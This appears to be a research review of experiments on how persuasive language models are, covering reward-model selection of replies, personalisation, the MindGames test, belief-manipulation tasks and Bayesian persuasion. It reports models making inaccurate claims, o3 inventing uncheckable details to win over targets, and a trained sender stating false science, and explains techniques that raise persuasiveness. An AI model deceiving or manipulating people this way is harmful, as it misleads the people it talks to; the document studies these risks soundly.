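An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political positions, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. *Science* published the paper in December 2025, and it is the study of 77,000 people that Gausen described.

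| Change to the persuader | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not clearly above zero) |
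| Instruction to give information instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the target | 0.4 |

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used to pre-train it. Size helped most clearly among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, where each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, yet the gap in persuasion between them was larger than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power. So even if planning improves with size, a commercial model's high persuasion score may only reflect how its company trained it to chat.

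Size matters even less when the model writes a single message. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues and tested the messages on 25,982 adults. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers conservatively assumed had 300 billion each. Their best-fitting curve predicts that a model ten times larger than those two would gain less than one point.

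To find out what the better models did differently, the researchers also scored the messages on features such as length, readability, moral language and emotional language. The only score that predicted persuasiveness was for whether the message was legible, on topic and in favour of the assigned side, and the largest models already had full marks on it. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that staying on topic, like correct grammar, is a basic requirement of persuasion that the leading models already meet.

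The *Science* study also compared eight instructions. One was just to be as persuasive as possible, and it produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two of the instructions are especially relevant to strategy:

- Deep canvassing had the model draw out and listen to the target's views before arguing. It did worse than the basic instruction.
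- Another instruction described six strategies, including information and deep canvassing, and let the model use any of them as it saw fit. It did less well than information alone.

Deep canvassing is a simple two-stage plan of eliciting a person's views and then making an argument. In a nine-minute conversation, listening left less time for giving information, and the models didn't make up for that loss. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to the strategies as current AI carries them out. A model that was better at listening might have made more use of what people told it.

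Claim density predicted persuasion here too. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but the interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only a few instructions to compare. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point larger effect. When the researchers combined the most effective settings, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

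Lying did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but its persuasive effect did not rise. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A persuader who considered later consequences would still have a reason to avoid them that a rating at the end of the chat does not give a model, since the target may look up a false statistic the next day and stop trusting whoever sent it.

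### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Of the two methods for training persuasion, imitation did little. The researchers took about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment and trained open models to write in the same way. The other method used a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, along with the change in each person's opinion.
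2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the outcome from the conversation up to any given point.
3. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 different drafts of each reply.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the target saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuader itself learned nothing from this. It wrote the same drafts as before, and the improvement came entirely from the selection. If the drafts' true persuasiveness and the scores both follow bell curves, the average gain per reply is

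gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' true persuasiveness, *r* is the correlation between the scores and that true persuasiveness, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best draft lies above the average. For 12 drafts *m* is about 1.63, and for 20 drafts about 1.87. If *s* is 1 point and *r* is 0.3, choosing among 12 drafts gains about 0.49 points per reply, and choosing among 20 gains about 0.56. More varied drafts or better predictions increase the gain much more than extra drafts do. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less from the method because their drafts were more alike.

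This procedure requires only that certain kinds of replies were associated with larger changes of opinion in the past. No step predicts what the target will say next. The persuader doesn't need to plan for a later message when it writes a draft, and the reward model doesn't search through possible continuations as a chess program does.

However, the researchers measured opinions before and after each conversation, not after every message, so the score is in effect a learned guess about how the conversation will end, and it doesn't account for anything after that. A question that changes nobody's mind by itself can still score highly if such questions have tended to lead to larger changes by the end. The selection can therefore produce some of the results of planning several messages ahead, although no part of the system plans. An experienced chess player can likewise see that a position is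 good without calculating any moves.

Using a reward model to choose each reply raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9 (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. So a model that is weak by the standards of its time can write persuasive text. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how small the whole system could be.

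The reward model also did more than raise the number of claims. On open models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation and raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of those points. An extra claim may have a larger effect when a model makes few of them, as the logarithm in the later study implies, but most of the gain probably came from picking better replies. Because the reward model reads the conversation so far, it could be picking replies that suit the particular target or ones that suit almost everybody.

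### Knowing the target in advance

If persuasion depended heavily on modelling the target, information about the target should make a model much more persuasive. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *The levers of political persuasion* tested several ways of using this information. In the simplest, the model received the target's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In others, the training or the reward model also used the target's age, education, party and similar details. On average, these methods added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than one point.

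Earlier experiments on personalised messages had given mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages that used the reader's personal data and messages that did not. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits changed attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

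The best-known evidence that personalisation makes a model more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts either, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Having the facts did not make human opponents more persuasive.

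The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without them. In *Author Correction*, Salvi and colleagues (September 2026) reported that this finding rested on a calculation error. The estimated advantage is 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128% (P = 0.07). This is too uncertain to establish that the facts helped, but a large benefit remains possible.

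The debates also raise a difficulty for the claim-density account. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Its human opponents wrote more, but the personalised version was still more persuasive. Volume may therefore explain AI's advantage over elite debaters without being necessary for beating ordinary people.

The small benefit in the *Science* study is the most precise estimate, and it has a simple explanation. Tailoring an argument helps only if different people respond to different arguments. If the same facts move most people by about the same amount, even a perfect model of the target would add little. Hackenburg and colleagues take their results to favour theories on which people differ only slightly in how they respond to arguments. If they are right, political opinion is a poor place to look for a link between persuasion and modelling the target.

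Personalisation in these experiments also means only that the model is given facts about the target before the conversation starts. A model without those facts can still respond to everything the target writes. The experiments compared a model given information in advance with one that had to get it from the conversation, so they don't show how much either model adapts.

Conversation made a larger difference. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added 2.9 points to that. For GPT-4.5, conversation added 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but their experiments were much smaller. The benefit could come from answering the target's particular objections, which would take some understanding of them. It could also come from quantity again, since an average conversation of seven turns contains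 far more text than one short message.

### Do newer models persuade better?

GPT-4o showed the clearest gain in persuasiveness from one version of a model to the next, between August 2024 and March 2025. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. But the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's, so general quality did not simply rise with persuasiveness.

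How persuasive a model is depends heavily on its developer. In a March 2026 comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The information instruction, which had worked best across the models in the *Science* study a year earlier, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so. This suggests that a higher density of claims does not always make a model more persuasive.

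Claude also did well in the contest with human experts, where Opus 4.6 was consistently the best AI persuader before the researchers chose it for the donation experiment. But a ranking of companies at one point in time can't show a trend. To find one, researchers would have to test successive models from the same developer with the same instructions, topics and kind of audience. Even a steady rise in scores might not reflect better planning, because newer models may also know more facts, write longer replies or follow instructions better, and each of these could raise a persuasion score on its own.

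## Modelling the target's mind

Moore and colleagues designed the game MindGames to measure a use of theory of mind that the usual tests miss. They fix the target's knowledge and preferences in advance, so they can check whether the persuader works them out. The persuader wins by telling the target the right facts and withholding others.

### Predicting a mind and changing one

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, someone moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move.

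A child might reason that Sally believes the marble is in the basket and will therefore look there. But the child could also just apply the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering beliefs. Moore and colleagues call predicting behaviour from learned links like this rule associative theory of mind. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind means using a causal theory of mind to change what someone believes or does.

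The rule and the causal understanding give the same answer about Sally, so a correct answer doesn't show which the child used. The test is harder if the child has to get Sally to look in the box. The child then has to consider whether Sally already knows about the move and, if not, think of a way to change her belief, such as telling her. Similarly, someone trying to persuade a friend to go vegan benefits from finding out whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the environment or likes to cook, because each calls for a different argument.

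The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate about theory of mind in language models to Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests without any training for them. Other researchers soon disputed this. Small changes to the test stories made the models' answers unreliable, which suggests that the models may have learned what such stories usually look like.

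Psychologists have also tested children by asking them to pick the argument that best suits a particular listener. This comes closer to testing planning theory of mind, but choosing among a few ready-made arguments is too easy for adults. MindGames is a harder test of the same kind.

### The rules of MindGames

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals. In the AI-policy version, each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three attributes: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. Three proposals with three effects each make nine facts. The target likes each attribute (+1), dislikes it (−1) or doesn't care about it (0), and scores a proposal by adding up the effects it knows about:

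score = sum of (value of the attribute × the proposal's effect on it)

The persuader knows all nine facts, but the target is missing four. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. With the five facts it has, the target prefers C, and if it knew all nine it would prefer B. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn the other two. Winning therefore takes strategic disclosure, which means choosing which true facts to reveal and which to withhold. (Economists study a related problem, the design of what another person will learn, as Bayesian persuasion.)

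In Moore and colleagues' example, the two winning facts are that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. The two losing facts are that B speeds up development and that B raises public trust. The table adds invented values for the five facts the target already knows. The target likes all three attributes.

| Proposal | What the target knows at first | Score at first | Score after the two winning facts | Score after all nine facts |
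|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on safety or trust | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Speeds up development, no effect on trust | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One winning fact is not enough. If the target learns only that A speeds up development, A and C both score 1. The computer program that plays the target in the first experiment breaks ties in favour of the proposal it initially preferred, so it stays with C.

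The game has two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and can win with a single well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out, which Moore and colleagues call elicitation. A good plan is to ask the target what it knows and likes, work out which facts would lead it to choose A, reveal those facts and then stop.

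Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced the game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They limited the persuader to eight messages of at most 300 characters each, so persuaders can write less freely than in an ordinary chat.

### What a random persuader would win

To find out how often a persuader would win by chance, suppose it reveals *n* facts at random and may repeat itself. Two of the nine facts lead to a win, two lead to a loss, and five make no difference.

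1. The chance of avoiding both losing facts in *n* picks is (7/9)^*n*.
2. If the persuader avoids them, all its picks come from the other seven facts. It then misses any one winning fact with a chance of (6/7)^*n*, and both with a chance of (5/7)^*n*.
3. Adding up the chances of missing each winning fact counts the cases where it misses both twice, so the formula adds (5/7)^*n* back.

The chance of winning is therefore

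P(*n*) = (7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*]

With two facts, the chance is about 2.5%. It peaks at 7.5% with six facts and falls to about 3.4% with twelve, because a persuader who says more is more likely to reveal a losing fact. The formula assumes that one losing fact is enough to make the persuader fail, although in the table a single fact about B only makes B tie with A. Moore and colleagues rounded the chance up to 10% for their first experiment and used 7.5% for the other two.

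A persuader could beat these odds without modelling the target's mind. In the example, a persuader who described A and C in full and never mentioned B would win, even without knowing the target's values. The persuader would still need to know which proposal the target prefers at the start, and this approach can fail when the target dislikes something about A. But Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline doesn't rule out simple rules of thumb, so a score above chance in the hidden condition is good evidence of planning theory of mind, but not proof.

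### Games against a rational bot

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. GPT-4o checked each message for revealed facts and for questions about what the bot knew or valued, and the bot gave a scripted reply. It answered questions truthfully and believed every fact it was told, but it never volunteered information. Eloquence and emotional appeals had no effect on it.

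The persuader was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It played about 200 games in each condition. The comparison group was 124 people who had played 401 games for the 2025 paper.

| Condition | Persuader | Games won | Questions per game | Facts revealed per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | o3 | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Hidden | People | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Revealed | o3 | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
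| Revealed | People | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When o3 could see the bot's knowledge and values, it won about three times as often as people did, but it did no better than a random persuader when it had to find them out.

The averages don't fully explain the failure, since o3 asked almost five questions per hidden game. In one transcript, it asked too late. o3 began by praising A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask about the target's preferences until its fourth message, and the target answered that it disliked both. By then o3 had told the target two facts that counted against A. It tried to recover by claiming that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the bot playing the target ignored the claim.

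The earlier model o1-preview made the same mistake in the 2025 paper. Its first message revealed about 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose during the game, from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight, as one would expect if they learned nothing useful from the replies.

People are an odd baseline here, because they did no better when they could see everything than when they had to ask. Some participants won all their games and others won none. Moore and colleagues suspected that many people struggled to understand the instructions, so 29% may be an average of people who understood the game and people who didn't.

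### The same game with human targets

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. They received a set of values to act on, the same partial information as the bot, and a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, targets followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so the persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Target's values | Condition | Persuader | Games | Persuader's success | Questions per game | Facts revealed per game |
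|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Hidden | o3 | 43 | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Assigned | Hidden | People | 44 | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Assigned | Revealed | o3 | 35 | 66% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Assigned | Revealed | People | 62 | 35% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Own | Hidden | o3 | 23 | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Own | Hidden | People | 57 | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Own | Revealed | o3 | 18 | 94% | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Own | Revealed | People | 48 | 54% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

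o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in both revealed conditions but in neither hidden one. An earlier abstract by Moore and colleagues had said that language models did better than people in all conditions.

The most surprising change is in the hidden condition, where o3 won 6% of its games against the bot but 51% against people with assigned values. The game was supposed to require asking questions, yet o3 asked these people fewer than it asked the bot, only about two in every five games.

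Moore and colleagues then calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts revealed in each conversation with a person. In the hidden games with assigned values, those facts would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, for both o3 and human persuaders. When targets followed their own values, o3 persuaded the person in 66% of all its games and would have persuaded the bot in 12%. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%.

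### Why people were easier to persuade

People volunteer information, so the persuaders had less need to ask for it. For example, a target who asks what plan A will do for technological progress probably cares about progress. But volunteered information can't fully explain the persuaders' success, because if they had used it to pick the right facts, those facts would usually have won over the bot too.

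People also treated ties differently from the bot. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot stayed with the one it had preferred first, while a person could go along with the persuader. The instructions encouraged people to go along by telling targets to listen to the other player. In the games with assigned values, people chose differently than the bot would have 39% of the time. About half of these cases were ties, and in nearly all the rest the person's choice was better, judged by all nine facts.

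So the persuaders didn't usually win by tricking people into bad choices. People were also easier to persuade than the bot. In the table of invented values, a persuader needs two facts to win over the bot but only one to make A tie with C, and an agreeable person may then switch to A. The 2% figure counts a message that produced a tie as a failure, so it understates how sensible the persuaders' messages were.

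Finally, o3 used arguments based on details that weren't in the game. In a discussion of school lunches, it told a target that a longer menu would waste 15% to 20% of the food. In another, about ocean energy, a target asked how o3's favoured plan would help marine life, and o3 described slow, shielded turbines, artificial reefs and a restoration fund worth 2% of revenue, none of which the target could check. Both targets chose o3's proposal, whereas the bot would have ignored these details.

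This looks like the claim density that predicted persuasion in larger experiments, but the evidence from MindGames is unclear. Moore and colleagues adjusted their results for message length and the number of different facts revealed. In the games with assigned values, o3 kept its lead after the adjustment, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of facts made no clear difference. However, o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from o3's other differences from people. The count of facts also left out invented details such as the turbines.

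Human persuaders also relied little on planning theory of mind when they talked to people. They asked about six questions per hidden game when the target was the bot but fewer than two when the target was human, and the facts they revealed to humans would almost never have persuaded the bot. Moore and colleagues suggest that planning theory of mind takes effort and people use it only when they have to. If so, the gap between persuading and planning isn't unique to language models, since people who can plan how to change someone's mind may still persuade mostly by other means.

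### Elicitation against computation

To explain o3's results, Moore and colleagues distinguish two skills needed to play MindGames well. The persuader has to elicit what the target knows and values, then compute which facts would change the target's choice. o3 was much worse than people at eliciting that information but much better at computing which facts would work.

The 2025 paper includes a small experiment on why models fail at the hidden game. The researchers gave several models four easier versions of it, with 20 games per version. o1-preview normally won between 10% and 20% of hidden games (the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent). A hint to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. Showing it a perfectly played game raised its success rate to 60%. Making it choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact raised the rate to 80%, about as high as when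 it could see everything.

Twenty games is a small sample, but the gain is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% interval for the 80% success rate is about 58% to 92%. o1-preview could evidently ask questions, understand the answers and choose the right facts, as long as the format included repeated reminders that it could ask.

Models without reasoning training had the opposite problem. They could elicit information about the target but couldn't work out what to do with it. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in the easier versions, in some cases covering everything the target knew and valued in every game, but they didn't win more often. In the ordinary revealed condition, they won at most 20% of games.

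Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because someone with a good model of another person would realise what they don't yet know about that person. That is reasonable, but the 80% result suggests that o1-preview failed to use an ability it largely had. Research on chatbots that assist users suggests something similar. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested how often models ask a question when a request is too vague to answer well, and none did so more than 11% of the time. A single instruction encouraging questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 1.6% to 38.4% on requests with an unclear purpose. The paper describes the ability as "suppressed rather than absent".

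Models that ask more questions don't always ask useful ones. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), models discussed purchases with shoppers, and no model learned more than 54% of what there was to learn about a shopper's preferences. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions only asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said clearly. These two papers study models trying to help someone, and a model may behave differently when it is trying to persuade. But they suggest that weak elicitation was still common well after o3.

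Whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't use it matters in practice. A company that wants its sales chatbot to learn about customers can tell it to ask two questions before recommending anything. If the model can already work out what follows from the answers, that instruction might be most of what it needs.

o3 may also have left its ability to compute unused. Against the bot, with everything revealed, it won 65% of its games. When it received the same kind of information about people with assigned values, the facts it revealed would have won over the bot only 17% of the time. It seems to have put its skill at choosing facts to less use with people, who could answer back, ask for details and change the subject. It still persuaded 66% of them.

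### How far the dissociation holds

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion and planning theory of mind are dissociable, meaning a model can have one without the other. They base this on o3, which showed no planning theory of mind against the bot but still persuaded people.

The bot's strangeness as a conversation partner is only a partial objection to the first part, because people had to deal with the same bot and won almost five times as often as o3 in the hidden condition. The bot never volunteers anything, and language models learn mostly from text in which people cooperate. Moore and colleagues accept that this could have put o3 at a disadvantage. They also list limits in working memory or in keeping track of information as possible causes of its low win rate.

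The bot's software also made mistakes. The researchers checked how GPT-4o had sorted 74 messages and found that it had missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact. Such errors add noise to every player's results, but o3 still won 65% of its revealed games.

The second part of the argument is weaker than the 7.5% baseline suggests, because the researchers calculated that figure for the bot. A person who picked one of the three proposals at random after the chat would choose the persuader's a third of the time. That is probably too high a baseline, since all the targets in the analysis had started with a different proposal and many would presumably have kept it. But nobody in these experiments had a neutral conversation, so we don't know how many targets would have changed their minds anyway. Human persuaders' success rates of 34% and 37% in the hidden conditions may therefore include some changes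 of mind that had little to do with persuasion.

o3's 51% in the hidden games with assigned values is stronger evidence. Treating the 43 games as independent gives a 95% interval from about 37% to 65%, which is above even the high baseline. Its 43% with people who followed their own values comes from 23 games, and the interval is about 26% to 63%. The last result, 94%, means that o3 won 17 of 18 games.

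These groups are so small because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the target's values. This removed about half of the completed games with assigned values. When targets followed their own values, it removed 125 of o3's 166 games. A mismatch in these games may mean that the target misread the information or that the survey measured their values inaccurately.

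Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with these games included. o3 still did significantly better than people in both revealed conditions, and its lead in the hidden condition with people's own values became significant too. But when targets held their own values, o3 no longer did significantly better in the revealed condition than in the hidden one. The exclusions therefore matter more to the finding that o3 benefited from seeing people's values than to the finding that it persuades at least as well as people do.

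The results are good evidence that a model can persuade agreeable people without first finding out what they know and want. This counts against the claim that persuasion requires planning theory of mind, at least for a choice between three policies in a short chat. But an experiment with one model can't show whether models with more planning theory of mind tend to persuade better. Moore and colleagues propose comparing each person's success at persuading the bot with their success at persuading real targets, and researchers could make the same comparison for a range of models. Moore's team also expects planning theory of mind to matter more when targets think carefully about what they hear, but hasn't yet tested this.

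The results may also be out of date. No one appears to have published MindGames results for a model newer than o3, and OpenAI alone has released several generations of GPT-5 models since o3. *The MindGames Challenge*, a contest at the AI conference NeurIPS, has almost the same name but tests models on different games, in which players coordinate or try to detect deception.

### Changing beliefs by action

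Evidence about planning theory of mind in a newer model comes from a task other than persuasion. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can give someone a particular belief by controlling what that person sees. In the test, NCP-ExploreToM, a model moves characters and objects between rooms until it has achieved a list of goals. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen.

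One goal, for example, is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room, while it is really in reception. A model can achieve this in three steps:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

Harder goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combine up to three goals that must all be met at the end. The researchers set each of 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. They also wrote a quiz version of every task, in which the events have already happened and the model answers questions about where things are and who believes what.

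The researchers tested six models and 40 people. The people had first passed two simple practice tasks, and they moved the characters with a mouse. The table gives pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved at least one false belief.

| | Created the beliefs | Passed the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
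| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

The quiz would have been a poor guide to which model could plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best quiz score but created the right beliefs less than half as often as GPT-5. GPT-5 also succeeded at 74 tasks whose quiz version it failed. This supports the worry about the Sally test that predicting someone's beliefs and causing them are different skills.

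GPT-5, released four months after o3, was the only model to do better than the human group. When all the beliefs were true, however, it and people did about equally well. Its overall pass rate also varied more with the setting, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points across the five settings, compared with about 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues say this sensitivity may mean that models rely more on associations between words than on one general ability.

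It's also debatable whether the test requires a causal theory of mind. A model could search for moves that produce the right result, using the rule that people believe what they last saw. Slater and colleagues allow that models may have used shortcuts. But a system that can use such a rule to give people beliefs it has chosen in advance, including false beliefs about what others believe, already does much of what a causal model is supposed to make possible. That makes it hard to distinguish from a system with a causal model by behaviour alone.

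GPT-5's result doesn't contradict o3's failure, because the two tests require different abilities. In NCP-ExploreToM, the model has exact information about how the characters form beliefs and can follow everything they see. That makes the test more like the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 also did better than people. GPT-5 didn't have to ask questions, find out what anyone wanted or deal with a character who refused to move. Its success is evidence that it can plan how to change beliefs, but not that it can elicit the information it would need to do so in a conversation.

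Having this ability also doesn't mean that GPT-5 uses it to persuade people. It may persuade mainly with facts and stock arguments, as o3 seems to have done even when it had enough information to choose its facts more carefully. Researchers could first test whether GPT-5 or a later model wins the hidden games against the bot. If it does, they could have it try to persuade people, sometimes letting it ask questions and sometimes not. If it persuaded people equally well without asking, its skill at elicitation would not explain its persuasiveness.

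## When persuasion does require planning

In most of the experiments on people, the targets had little to lose by agreeing, and persuaders did better by telling them more. Economists have studied a harder case, in which the target is rational, knows that the persuader is biased and wants to avoid a mistake. Planning what to reveal can then double the persuader's success rate, but a plan that aims for slightly more can reduce it to zero.

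### The prosecutor and the judge

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. A sender picks a rule for revealing information and tells the receiver what the rule is. The receiver sees what the rule produces, revises their beliefs using Bayes' theorem (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and then does what they expect to be best for them.

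The usual example has a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can't lie about what an investigation finds, but can decide how it works. Suppose that, out of every 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and some of the 70 who are innocent.

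| Innocent people flagged | Total flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 75% | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | 60 |
| 35 | 65 | 46% | 0 |
| 70 | 100 | 30% | 0 |

To find the best row, the prosecutor has to solve a small optimisation problem. Let *g* be the share of guilty defendants whom the investigation flags and *q* the share of innocent ones. The prosecutor wants to maximise the conviction rate,

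0.3*g* + 0.7*q*

but the judge convicts flagged people only if at least half of them are guilty, which requires

0.3*g* ≥ 0.7*q*

Flagging every guilty person (*g* = 1) is best, because each one adds a conviction and allows one innocent person to be convicted too. The largest *q* the judge will accept is then 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, so the conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%.

An investigation that reveals everything leads to conviction in only 30% of cases because it makes the judge certain about each guilty defendant, when a 50% probability of guilt would have been enough. The best rule groups the guilty defendants with as many innocent ones as possible while keeping the probability of guilt within the group at 50%. In general, if the starting probability of guilt *p* is below the judge's threshold *t*, the highest possible conviction rate is *p*/*t*.

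The rule is public, so the judge is never fooled, but the judge gains nothing from the investigation. The judge would be wrong about 30 people in 100 either way, by acquitting everybody without the investigation or by convicting 30 innocent people with it.

This takes strategic reasoning. The prosecutor has to know the judge's starting belief and threshold, predict the judge's response to every possible report, and choose the rule accordingly. Stock arguments for conviction don't help, because the judge reacts only to the probabilities.

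Planning over time matters when the facts can change. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely in which bad news may arrive at any moment. For example, a travel agent may have a customer who will cancel a trip once a strike seems more likely than not, and who grows more worried every day. The agent does best to say nothing until the customer is about to cancel, and only then start releasing news. To do this, the agent has to keep track of what the customer believes and plan how to use that estimate.

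### Turning the theory into a test

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses this theory to test how well one language model persuades another. The researchers took claims from four collections of human arguments, including Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. A sender model argued for each claim, and the receiver, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), rated its own support for the claim from 1 to 7. The researchers instructed the receiver to act as a rational Bayesian who understood that the sender was trying to influence it. Conversations lasted either one or three rounds.

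DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best, raising support by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 1.04 points in three rounds and GPT-4o by 0.62. Size alone explains little of the difference between models, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gained 0.44 points and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 0.42.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on an even smaller sender, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it for moving the receiver. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, close to the 70-billion-parameter model's gain but well short of GPT-4o's. It also improved against two receivers it hadn't trained with, so it had learned more than how to move one particular model.

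The skill the sender learned may have little to do with planning. In one example, the claim is that ice melts when heated, and the receiver oddly starts out neutral. The untrained sender gives a short explanation, and the receiver stays neutral. The trained sender writes several paragraphs about hydrogen bonds, salt and pressure, wrongly adding that the melting point rises as the ice gets hotter, and the receiver begins to agree. One example can't show what the training usually did, but here the sender seems to rely more on packing in claims than on choosing carefully what to disclose.

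The test also leaves out most of what makes the prosecutor's problem hard. The sender gets a claim to argue for, but no stated starting probability and no rule to commit to, and the setup doesn't make any particular true fact backfire. A sender can therefore do well just by producing good evidence, which was among the most common strategies for both small and large models.

The researchers report two signs of strategy. Larger models' messages became less alike as a conversation went on. This could mean that the models were choosing what to disclose at each stage, or equally that they had more to say. Persuasion also worked better when the receiver had medium or high initial confidence in the claim. This roughly fits the theory, because in the prosecutor's case persuasion achieves most when the judge starts just short of convicting. But it would also fit if the receiver were simply easier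 to persuade of something it already half believed.

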